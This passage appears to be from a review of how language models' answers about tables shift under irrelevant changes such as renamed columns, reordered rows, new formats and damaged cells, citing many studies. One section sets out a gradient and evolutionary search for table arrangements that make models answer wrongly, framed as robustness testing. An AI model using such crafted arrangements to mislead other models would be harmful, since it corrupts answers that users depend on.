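Column order mattered less than names or row order in most of these settings. The effects of different changes are also not additive. With exponential inputs and 20 examples, shuffling the columns changed the error by 8.6%, while shuffling them and also switching to JSON changed it by only 1.5%.

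### The controls

Liu and colleagues told the models to pick the most probable token at every step, but GPT-4o-mini could still give slightly different answers to an identical prompt. They therefore ran every setting a second time with nothing changed. For each test row they compared the movement between the two identical runs with the movement caused by the change:

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = |f(x) - f'(x)|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{change}} = |f(x) - f_{\text{change}}(x)|.$$

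The change moved predictions significantly more than the rerun did (at the 0.001 level) in all but two settings. The exceptions were the model fine-tuned on normal inputs when tested with new names and when tested with rounded numbers. Random token choice therefore does not explain the sensitivity. The test gives little information about the size of the sensitivity, since 1,000 rows are enough to detect a small difference.

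The control also revealed a case of the offsetting changes described earlier. With 20 examples and normal inputs, shuffling the columns changed the average error by 0.08%, but individual predictions changed significantly more than they did on a rerun.

The random-forest control described earlier used a different benchmark, the change in error when a model is retrained on the same data with a new random seed. A small neural network also passed this test, since shuffling the columns changed its error by 0.01%, the same as a new seed. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, the "row order" change was itself a new seed, and it changed the error by 5.1% with normal inputs. New names, shuffled columns and rounding each changed the error by less. Only the switch to JSON, at 23.8%, clearly exceeded the effect of a new seed. One new seed gives a rough estimate of the noise, but it suggests that most of the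 fine-tuned model's measured sensitivity is no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

A last check was whether the model would behave better if told that row order carries no information. After the reversed examples, Liu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the examples were in no particular order. The errors, for exponential inputs, were:

| Prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
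|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.875 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| Reversed | 1.480 | 1.019 | 0.798 |
| Reversed, with the instruction | 1.261 | 0.890 | 0.828 |

They call the instruction clearly ineffective, which is a bit harsh. It undid about a third of the increase in error from reordering with 10 examples and half with 20, but slightly increased the error with 500. The comparison also omits the original order with the instruction. Without that result, we can't tell whether the instruction made the model less sensitive to order, because the added sentence may change the error whatever the order.

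### Where the 82% comes from

The 82% figure is one result, for new names, ten examples and exponential inputs. The table shows it with the other results for exponential inputs, including those for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Change | GPT-4o-mini, 10 | GPT-4o-mini, 20 | GPT-4o-mini, 500 | Llama-3-8B, 10 | Llama-3-8B, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 82.1 | 39.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
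| Column order | 1.4 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| Row order | 69.2 | 32.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 3.7 |

The formula omits the sign of the change, but the error almost certainly rose. An 82% fall, from 0.875 to 0.16, would mean that ten examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on 4,000 rows. An 82% rise puts the error at about 1.59, the same as always predicting the average, so the new names removed all the benefit GPT-4o-mini had gained from its ten examples.

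This is a serious failure, but the predictions were already poor. The error before the renaming was eleven times that of linear regression, although linear regression had 4,000 rows. Ten examples are barely enough to determine ten weights even without noise, so any method has to rely on assumptions, and irrelevant names may have influenced which ones the model made. Scarce data cannot fully explain the effect, however. Renaming still changed the error by 29% with normal inputs when the model had five hundred examples, which determine the weights almost completely.

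Llama-3-8B fitted the data slightly better than GPT-4o-mini and was much less sensitive to the five changes, none of which moved its error by as much as 10%. Either the model or the prompt format could explain the gap, because Llama received each example as a separate question with its answer, whereas GPT-4o-mini received all the examples in one block.

Each of these figures also rests on a single variant of the change, such as one shuffle or one alternative naming style, and on one simulated dataset, while the random-forest figures are averages over 100. Another shuffle could have given a quite different number. Because the measure ignores direction, chance alone always produces some apparent sensitivity, with no negative values to cancel it. The experiment shows convincingly that irrelevant changes move the predictions of two small models, now well behind the best models, but it does not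 establish a typical size for the effect, and I would not quote 82% as one.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the number of columns

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked why language models do worse than classical methods on tables. Both had earlier co-written a paper on Nexus, a model built for tables, so they are not neutral about the answer.

They began with 19 small classification datasets, 17 of them public and two synthetic, and dropped eight. Claude had memorised four, and on the other four no classical method did better than always choosing the most common class. To compare the remaining eleven they rescaled accuracy:

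$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{acc}_{\text{majority}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{best}} - \text{acc}_{\text{majority}}}.$$

A score of 0 means doing no better than always predicting the most common class, and 1 means doing as well as the best classical method on the unaltered data. Claude averaged 0.42. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible reasons for this result.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result for Claude |
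|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | Improved least of all methods, and stayed far below them at full separation |
| CSV text hides the columns | Put the answer itself in one column among up to 60 others | Found and copied it almost perfectly |
| Long numbers | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Too many test rows per request | Send a half or a quarter of them at a time | Score of 0.41 both times |
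| Too many columns | Replace the columns by random mixtures, from one up to the original number | Score fell as columns were added |

In the last test, each new column is a random weighted sum of all the old ones, such as 0.4 × area + 0.9 × bedrooms + 0.2 × age. A table with only a few of these sums has lost information, and adding more restores it, so the eight classical methods held steady or improved as the number of columns grew. But Claude's score fell by about 0.009 per column. With roughly 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

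A second version of the test starts with two columns of data and mixes them to produce as many as 64. This adds no information, and removes none if the mixing is reversible, so it is an irrelevant change by the definition used earlier. Claude's accuracy nevertheless dropped steeply, while the classical methods again held steady or improved. The study therefore shows a failure of invariance, but exporting a spreadsheet with different settings would not cause this kind of change.

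Older models had shown the same weakness. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave 20 labelled examples of a simple linear rule to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With two columns, both models did about as well as logistic regression. As the number of columns grew, the models' performance fell faster than that of the classical methods.

When Claude succeeds, it predicts much like a distance-based method. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labelled points from each of 20 two-dimensional patterns, such as spirals and checkerboards, and asked for the classes of 400 others. Its answers agreed 91.6% of the time with a Gaussian process, a method in which nearby points count most, and 91.0% with the single nearest neighbour. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, also behaved most like distance-based methods. On the real tables, the closest of 252 classical models agreed with Claude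 on only 64.8% of predictions. Mixing in random guesses, with more guesses for tables with more columns, raised the agreement by at most 0.64 points, so a good method with added noise does not fully explain Claude's failures on wide tables.

Claude's explanations are of little help here. When asked for the rule behind its predictions, it gave one that fitted the data for 6 of the 20 patterns. For another 4, its predictions were largely right but the rule it gave was wrong.

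The five tests cover only Claude Opus 4.6, on small tables and without tools. Each request had to finish within 60 seconds, which may have cut short any lengthy working.

### Steady accuracy and changing answers

Rounding made no difference to Claude's accuracy but changed GPT-4o-mini's error by up to 5.7%. These results do not necessarily contradict each other or show progress between model generations.

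Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for a trend across eleven datasets, so gains on one dataset offset losses on another. Liu and colleagues ignored the sign of each change, so gains and losses could not cancel. If rounding raises the error by 5% on one table and lowers it by 5% on the next, the average change is zero by the first method and 5% by the second. Accuracy is also less sensitive than numeric error, because a prediction can change substantially without crossing into another class.

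The test of the CSV layout is even further from a test of invariance. It shows that Claude can find one column in a wide table. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not rewrite the table as JSON or reorder its columns, and the headings were column numbers, so there were no names to replace. Their results do not show how many of Claude's individual answers would stay the same after such changes.

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, measured this sensitivity directly in newer models than those Liu and colleagues used. They gave seven models 3,481 rows from ten classification datasets and counted the rows whose predicted class changed. Three of the models were ordinary language models (GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B). The other four were decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

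Switching the format, for example from a list of values to JSON or sentences, changed 12–21% of the classifications. Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15–23%. Resending the identical request to the open models changed 2–9%. Across six rewrites of the table, the share of rows on which a model changed its answer at least once ranged from 31.7% for a decision model called Clef to 42.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

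GPT-6 Luna ran with random sampling, so its figure includes a good deal of noise. The decision model built on it, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, always gave the same answer to an identical request, so sampling noise does not explain why 39.6% of its classifications changed under at least one rewrite.

The overall scores barely reflected this. Macro-F1, the usual measure here, which weighs all classes equally, shifted by between a fraction of a point and 7 points, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues explain that the changes fall mostly on borderline rows, where a model is right about as often as it is wrong. The example of the four houses shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude's accuracy could have stayed flat in the same way while many of its answers changed, but nobody has counted the changed answers, so this is a conjecture.

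Borderline rows are easy to spot if the model supplies probabilities. Rewriting the table changed only 0.9% of the decision model Jev's answers on the quarter of rows where it was most confident. Asking a language model to state its confidence works much less well. After a rewrite, 22.5% of the answers that GPT-6 Luna had rated most confident changed, partly because of sampling noise.

Like GPT-4o-mini, the seven models were not especially good at the task. The best, GPT-6 Luna, had a macro-F1 of 62.5, compared with 80.0 for gradient-boosted trees trained on all the training rows. A model with fewer borderline cases might change fewer answers.

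Zhang and colleagues renamed the answer options but not the columns, so the neutral renaming that produced the 82% has not yet been repeated on a current model.

### When names carry information

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much informative column names help a predictor. They had five language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B) predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets, six of them released after all five models' training data ended. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean of the test values.

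With only five examples, correct names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.343 compared with no names. Other versions of the names helped less:

| Names | Gain in $R^2$ over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with the values rescaled | 0.234 |
| Attached to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| From an unrelated field | −0.063 |

So the benefit comes from names that fit their columns, and a meaningful word on the wrong column barely helps. With 100 examples, the gain from correct names shrank to 0.04 because the model could get most of the same information from the numbers.

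Ma and colleagues also built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had equal values in every example, so the examples could not show which input played which role. Swapping the two names reversed the predicted relation. The predictions were therefore sensitive to names, as a sensible person's would be in this case.

A model may react strongly to altered column names even if the correct names do not help it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests whether the correct names help by re-running TabLLM, an earlier method for classifying table rows written as text. The re-run replaces the names with neutral labels such as "feature_001" and keeps the template, field order and number format. The original comparison removed the names and the template together, so its results could not show which of them mattered.

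The results of Ma and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the collapse that Garnelo and Czarnecki found. With 100 examples, on tables with 4 to 30 input columns, the five language models had a median $R^2$ of 0.865, against 0.846 for the best trained methods. Names explain little of this, because the figure would still be about 0.82 without them. The two studies used different datasets, and Ma and colleagues had the models predict numbers rather than classes. They also asked for one prediction per request, although Claude gained nothing from smaller batches. It is too broad to conclude that language models fail on wide tables until someone runs both tasks on the same model and tables.

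### Memorised tables

Bordt and colleagues devised several tests of whether a model has memorized a public dataset. In one, the model is given consecutive rows from a random place in the file and must write out the next row exactly. Predictive skill alone can't reproduce someone else's measurements to the last digit, so success shows that the model has memorized data from the file. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model may have memorized the table but not reproduce it on request. GPT-4 could generate the complete Iris and Wine datasets, both common in textbooks.

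A language model can appear to forecast accurately when it is recalling its training data. Given 20 days of the NASDAQ share index, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value with a typical error of 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered. For 2022, which the training data did not cover, the typical error was 1.30%, slightly worse than that of repeating the previous day's value.

To see how memorization affects tests of sensitivity to presentation, Bordt and colleagues prepared four versions of each dataset. The first was the original, and the second changed a few unimportant digits. The third reworded the column names without changing their meaning, recoded categories, rounded numbers and left out the dataset's name. The fourth used headings such as "X1" and put all numbers on a standard scale. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on some of these versions.

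| Dataset | Evidence of memorisation | Original | Digits altered | Reworded | Meaning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | yes | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Wine | yes | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Adult (incomes) | first rows only | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| ACS Income | no | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| ICU (patients) | no | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |

Across five memorised datasets, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 6 points between the original and the reworded version, mostly because of Titanic and Wine. On the new datasets it hardly changed. The 16-point loss on Titanic probably occurred because the changes stopped GPT-4 from recognising the passengers, so a tester who used only that dataset would have wrongly attributed the loss to sensitivity to wording. Removing the meaning altogether also lowered accuracy on most of the new datasets, which agrees with the finding that informative names help.

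Memorisation can also hide sensitivity. In Garnelo and Czarnecki's memorisation probe, Claude recovered many of the missing labels in four datasets from the numbers alone, without column names. A renaming test on such a table might find perfectly stable answers because the model had memorised them. A neutral heading does not always conceal the original one, either. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, shown a few rows of a public heart disease dataset, supplied column names such as "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG" word for word.

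Filtering test data out of the training data is difficult. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained on about four million tables. They searched those tables for the test data behind the model's best results and found a complete copy of one dataset, on women's employment. They point out that the same records can circulate under slightly different column names, so the usual search for duplicates misses them. The model did less well on yes-or-no questions, where its median advantage over always choosing the most common class was 2.5 percentage points.

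Simulated data, as in Liu and colleagues, avoid the problem entirely, and datasets released after a model's training mostly avoid it. The ten classification datasets that Zhang and colleagues used were available by 2024, so the models tested may have been trained on some of them. A model that recalled an answer could have repeated it under every rewrite, or a rewrite could have disrupted the recall and changed the answer. The share of changed answers on unfamiliar tables might therefore be higher or lower than a third.

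## Language models answering questions about rearranged and damaged tables

Questions about a table's contents allow a stricter test than predictions do, because the table contains the correct answers. The house of 120 m² costs 312 however the table is arranged, so if reordering changes a model's answer about its price, at least one of the two answers is wrong. But if reordering changes the predicted price of house 6 from 265 to 270, the table doesn't show which prediction is worse.

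Researchers began testing language models on rearranged and damaged tables before the current models existed. *RobuT* (2023) contains 143,477 pairs of original and altered test items. *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (Singha, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) tested eight kinds of noise across eight table formats. *FREB-TQA* (2024) moved the row or column with the answer to different parts of the table, and also turned rows into columns.

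### Random and worst-case arrangements

In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the table arrangements that most harm language models' answers. They allowed the data rows and columns to be in any order as long as the header row stayed on top, so a table with eight data rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, arrangements.

The researchers excluded questions that depend on the table's order, such as those about the last row. They searched for words like "first", "last" and "top", checked the hits by hand, and removed 3.0% of the questions in WTQ (Wikipedia tables), 0.6% in FeTaQA and none in TATQA (financial tables). Because they filtered only by the wording of the questions, shuffling can still destroy information in the remaining tables. In a financial report, for example, a line such as "of which short-term" gets its meaning from the line above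 it.

Gemini 2.5 compared each reply with the correct answer and gave it a score from 0 to 1. It did not see the table, so its verdict could not depend on the arrangement. The average scores on WTQ were:

| Model | Original | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Evolutionary search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | not run |
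| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The evolutionary search tries a few arrangements, keeps the most harmful ones, recombines them and repeats, using 30 queries per question. Although TableLLM was trained on table questions, it lost about the same share of its score as the general models.

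The drop after a single random shuffle is the most informative figure for ordinary use, and it varies a lot between datasets. GPT-4o lost 0.17 on WTQ, 0.28 on TATQA and 0.04 on FeTaQA. If shuffling broke up some of TATQA's financial tables, part of the loss there came from damage to the tables rather than from sensitivity to an irrelevant change.

The "worst of 20" column calls for more caution because chance alone lowers the worst of many results. The study reports no reruns of the original tables, which would show how large this effect is.

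Reversing the rows lowered scores much less than shuffling them. On WTQ, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.04 and Llama's by 0.05, although reversal moves almost every row. Reversal keeps neighbouring rows together, and a table sorted by year or rank stays sorted. The models may be better at reading sorted tables than scrambled ones. That would be reassuring for users, who often re-sort a spreadsheet but seldom shuffle it. Reversing the columns lowered GPT-4o's score more, by 0.13.

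As with prediction, the change in average accuracy understates how many individual answers change. *RoTA* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model a separate representation of the table's structure alongside the text. Shuffling the rows and columns of the text while leaving that representation unchanged lowered accuracy on the StructQA dataset from 65% to 57%, but only 55% of the answers stayed the same.

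### How the gradient search works

Trying all 1.6 billion arrangements is hopeless, so Dong and colleagues first turn the problem into a continuous one. We can write a reordering as a grid of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column to show which old row goes to which new place. They replace the zeros and ones with fractions that still add up to 1 along every row and column, for instance

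$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This grid fills the first place with a blend of 80% of the first house and 20% of the second. No real table looks like that, but the blending happens in the vectors that represent the tokens, and the model can process those. A small change in the fractions now causes a small change in the output. The search can therefore follow the gradient, much as training does, except that it adjusts the table instead of the model's weights and makes the correct answer less likely. It maximises

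$$L(D_r, D_c) - \lambda\,[H(D_r) + H(D_c)],$$

where $D_r$ and $D_c$ are the grids for rows and columns, $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and

$$H(D) = -\sum_{i,j} D_{ij} \log D_{ij}$$

is the entropy. The entropy is zero for a real reordering and about 1.0 for the blend above, so the penalty, with $\lambda = 10$, pushes the fractions towards zeros and ones. After 20 steps, a matching algorithm picks the real reordering closest to the fractions, which in the example leaves both houses where they were. The search takes about ten seconds per question on one data-centre chip.

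In the paper's example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which sports competition had the largest average match attendance. It correctly named the State of Origin series, with 62,202. When the table was rearranged, it copied out the rows with garbled names and numbers, and its reply broke off at "62" without naming a competition. In this one case, the model's attention to the cell with the right name also fell to less than a quarter of its former level.

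Rearranging both the rows and the columns of a table can lower a model's score by more than the sum of the drops from rearranging each alone. On FeTaQA, rearranging only the rows lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.02, rearranging only the columns lowered it by 0.05, and rearranging both lowered it by 0.19.

The gradient search needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it cannot run directly on GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker could instead try arrangements found on an open model, but Dong and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. Their results show that random and lightly searched orders harm the closed models' performance, but do not show whether optimised orders carry over from open models.

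Finding a worst case proves that a harmful arrangement exists, but not how common such arrangements are. The house table has six rows and, counting the house number, five columns, so it has 720 × 120 = 86,400 arrangements. If one in a thousand misleads a model, there are about 86 bad ones. A good search will find one and count the question as failed, even though a random shuffle would mislead the model only once in a thousand times. The worst case matters when the person who supplies the table gains from a wrong answer, as a borrower sending a spreadsheet to a lender might. For everyone else, the results for random and reversed orders are a better guide.

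Newer models that can run code seem less affected by reordering. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a sandbox for running programs and tested them with twelve kinds of change that preserve the answer. They measured how often a model that had answered a question correctly got it wrong after a change. Averaged over two datasets, the rate was 9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 13% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for the small Qwen3-30B-A3B. Shuffling rows and shuffling columns were among the least harmful changes. For all eight models, the most harmful change was adding rows explicitly labelled as not being observations. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the count includes only questions that the model first answered correctly.

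### Damage that the model has to repair

A model should ignore the reordering of a table, but it has to notice damage and undo it. Suppose the price column of the five priced houses shifts down by one cell. House 1 now has no price, 389 is alone in an extra row at the bottom, and the house of 120 m² appears beside 261. The correct answer is still 312, but a model that accurately reads the table as it stands will answer 261. A lower score on damaged tables therefore measures a failure to question the input, which is a different fault from sensitivity to presentation.

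Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, built 506 damaged versions of Wikipedia tables, each with its original question and answer. Of these, 241 have semantic damage, meaning that the values or labels make no sense as written. Examples are "S7" for 57, stray symbols inside numbers, swapped decimal separators and a weight given in cubic centimetres. The other 265 have structural damage: columns shifted down, rows shifted sideways, merged or split entries, and footnotes inside cells.

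A program first made 3,891 damaged versions. A language model and then five human annotators filtered them, keeping only those where the original answer still held and the damage affected how to work it out. The scores therefore describe performance on hard cases and cannot be used to estimate how often a typical messy file leads to an error.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when the models received the data table as text. The warning was an instruction to correct any structural or semantic inconsistencies before the analysis.

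| Set-up | Clean | Damaged | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with code sandbox | 84.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with code sandbox | 87.6 | 78.9 | 84.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 68% on damaged tables matches the average over ten set-ups of these two models. In some of these set-ups, the models received the table as an image or only as an uploaded file. Claude did considerably better when it had the table as text and a sandbox to work in.

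The sandbox made little difference on clean tables but added four to six points on damaged ones. The warning raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points with the sandbox and by three without it. With both the sandbox and the warning, Claude correctly answered 90% of the questions on semantically damaged tables, about as many as on clean ones. The warning may still lower accuracy on clean tables, because a model told to look for faults may "repair" figures that were right. Dutta and colleagues report no scores for clean tables with the warning.

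Slipped columns remained difficult. With text and a sandbox, Claude got 52% of these questions right without the warning and 57% with it. The best result in any set-up was 70%. Claude got 100% right when rows had slipped sideways. A likely reason is that a sideways slip puts an area of 150 under "bedrooms", which is obviously wrong, while a column of prices that has slipped down still contains only plausible prices. For GPT-5.4 without code, the score on slipped columns fell slightly with the warning, from 26% to 23%. About 60 tables have this kind of damage, so this difference amounts to about two tables.

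Dutta and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on clean and damaged tables, using worked solutions that show how to inspect the table, flag and repair any fault, and then compute the answer.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Damaged, before | Damaged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.1 | 31.5 | 18.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.6 | 55.9 | 30.4 | 39.1 |

The figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that models can learn to detect and repair damage on their own. Gemma improved by 23 points on clean tables and by 9 on damaged ones, so it seems mainly to have become better at answering questions about tables. It kept 93% of its clean accuracy on damaged tables before the training, but only 70% afterwards. The gains on damaged tables also varied considerably between training runs, with standard deviations of 4.0 points for Gemma and 6.6 for Qwen.

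When a table is too damaged to support an answer, a model should point out the problem instead of answering. Shi and colleagues tested this by deleting necessary data or adding contradictions until the question had no supported answer. They gave one point for a justified refusal or request for clarification and half a point for a reply that mentioned the problem but answered anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 24% of the possible points. Across all eight models, the score was 16.5% when information was missing and 0.5% when the table contained conflicting values or two different columns with the same heading. The models mostly ran a calculation that still worked on the damaged table and reported its result.

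Wolff and Hulsebos had found something similar in smaller models. Llama 3.1's accuracy on sums fell from 41% to 30% when they shuffled the columns and to 20% when they duplicated some rows. It mentioned the duplicates in 27% of its replies. Qwen2.5 mentioned them in 8%, though its accuracy on sums hardly changed.

### Where the errors sit

Row order also matters when a model has to find errors in a table. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, studied reordering and errors together, using tables from *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark with missing values, outliers, inconsistent formats and other faults. They call a row critical if it contains an error that can affect the answer. In 60 tables, they moved the critical rows as a block from the front to the back and asked three models to list all rows with relevant errors. The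 contents of each table and the correct list stayed the same.

| Model | All critical rows found, block at front | Block at back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Spreading the critical rows out also made the models less likely to find them all. Qwen Plus found every critical row 72% of the time when the rows were close together and 56% of the time when they were far apart. This measure counts a single missed row as a complete failure. The average share of critical rows that Qwen Plus found fell much less, from 82% to 77%. When the rows were scattered, the model still found most of them but more often missed one or two.

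Both effects were smaller when the models could inspect the table with Python. With Python access, moving the rows to the back raised the rate by 3 to 7 points, and spreading them out lowered it by 2 to 4 points. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Finding the errors turned out to be the smaller part of the problem. In 154 tables that people had reviewed, the researchers compared the original version, one with a mark on every relevant error, and one with the errors already corrected or the unusable rows removed. The percentages of correct answers, with code available, were:

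| Model | Original | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

The small gains from marking may be due to chance. The models answered nearly every question when given repaired tables, so their difficulty was in deciding what a faulty value should have been or whether to leave the row out, not in the arithmetic. The comparison slightly favors repair, because a repaired table already reflects those decisions.

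Zhang, Fan and colleagues also used the sensitivity to order to find errors in tables. They had a model inspect five random row orders of the same table, pooled the suspected errors, and gave the list to a model with code and instructions for checking and repairing them. This raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points across five models, though the smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, may be due to chance. They also had models inspect the unchanged table five times, to separate the effect of shuffling from that of repeated inspection. Qwen Plus found all critical rows in 79% of tables when the rows were shuffled and in 59% when they were not. Its final answers were only 4 points more accurate with shuffling, which could be due to chance, and the longer lists also contained more false alarms.

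### Comparison with numeric prediction

GPT-4o's drop from 0.95 to 0.78 can't be compared directly with the 82% shift in GPT-4o-mini's prediction error, so the two figures don't show that answering questions is the safer use. GPT-4o lost 18% of its original score, but the prediction study measured error. The nearest equivalent here is the distance from a perfect score, which grew from 0.05 to 0.22, an increase of 340%. The tables were also changed in different ways, since the 82% shift came from new column names and GPT-4o's drop came from new positions.

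Zhang and colleagues' study of decision models allows a fairer comparison because it tested the same seven models with similar rewrites on two tasks, classifying rows and judging whether a table supported or refuted a claim. When the researchers changed the row order, they left out claims about positions, such as "first". New formats and new row or column orders changed 3–13% of the verdicts on claims (excluding GPT-6 Luna, which samples randomly), compared with 12–23% of the row classifications. The models were also more accurate on claims, at 79–90%, so they probably had fewer borderline cases where a rewrite could change the answer.

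The gap narrows if we count every item that changed under at least one rewrite of the table. Excluding GPT-6 Luna, these items made up 18–38% of the claims and 32–40% of the rows. Claims went through ten kinds of rewrite and rows through six, so each claim had more chances to change.

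## Why order, names and format affect a language model's output

A language model has to be sensitive to order because order carries meaning in most text. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" contain the same words but mean different things. However, models also react to order when it carries no meaning, and to neutral names and extra decimal places. Possible causes are position in the input, the way the tokeniser divides the text, associations learned in pretraining, and rounding errors in the hardware.

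### How a transformer registers order

Take the attention formula given earlier, drop the restriction to earlier tokens, and give the network no information about position. The new vector for token $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $v_j$ is a further vector that the network derives from token $j$. If we reorder the tokens, both sums contain the same terms in a different order. Each token therefore gets the same new vector as before and takes it along to its new place. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives the proof in matrix form. Since each layer works on the output of the layer before, the property holds for the whole network, as *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves.

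Such a network treats its input as a set, except that repeated tokens count. It could not tell `70,2,40` from `40,2,70`, so it would be useless for bare CSV, where a value's position identifies its column. The property would be useful for a table whose cells identify their column in some other way, and the tabular models in the next section build on it.

Position encodings break the symmetry on purpose. Rotary encoding, a common kind, turns $q_i$ and $k_j$ by angles proportional to their places in the text. In two dimensions, if $\varphi$ is the original angle between them, their product changes from $|q_i||k_j|\cos\varphi$ to

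$$|q_i||k_j|\cos(\varphi + (i-j)\theta).$$

The attention weight now depends on the distance $i-j$ between the tokens, and swapping two columns changes the distances.

The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, also breaks the symmetry. In `70,2,40`, the vector for 2 can take in 70 but not 40. Swapping 70 and 40 reverses this. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work that successfully trained masked transformers with no position encoding.

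The mask's effect can be seen in an example with three tokens, where each token attends equally to every token the mask allows. The table gives each token's share of the influence on the last token's vector.

| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

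With two layers, the first token gains influence because it has already influenced the vectors of the other two. Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the last row, the old vector and the new result have equal weight. The last token then keeps more of its own influence, and the middle token has the least.

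Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the U-shape for networks with residual connections and found it in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2. Removing the rotary encoding from untrained Qwen2 made almost no difference. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, add that neither the mask nor the residual connections force a U-shape on their own.

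The theory also fits trained models fairly well. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each layer of ten models relies on attention and on the residual path, then used these measurements to predict the influence of each position. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. When they rescaled the attention part of the network, influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

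Influence here means how much a small change to a token's vector would change the output, which is not the same as how well the model uses the token. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and wrong answers for future work. Training data also affect which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list. When the match could be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured early positions, without a U-shape. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with position encodings did worst on matches in the middle.

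### Attention to the rows and columns of a table

Liu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B as it predicted numbers from ten examples. Let $O$ be the tokens of the predicted number and $P_k$ the tokens of example $k$. They defined the attention to that example as

$$\text{RowAttn}(k) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\sum_{p \in P_k} \text{Attn}(o,p),$$

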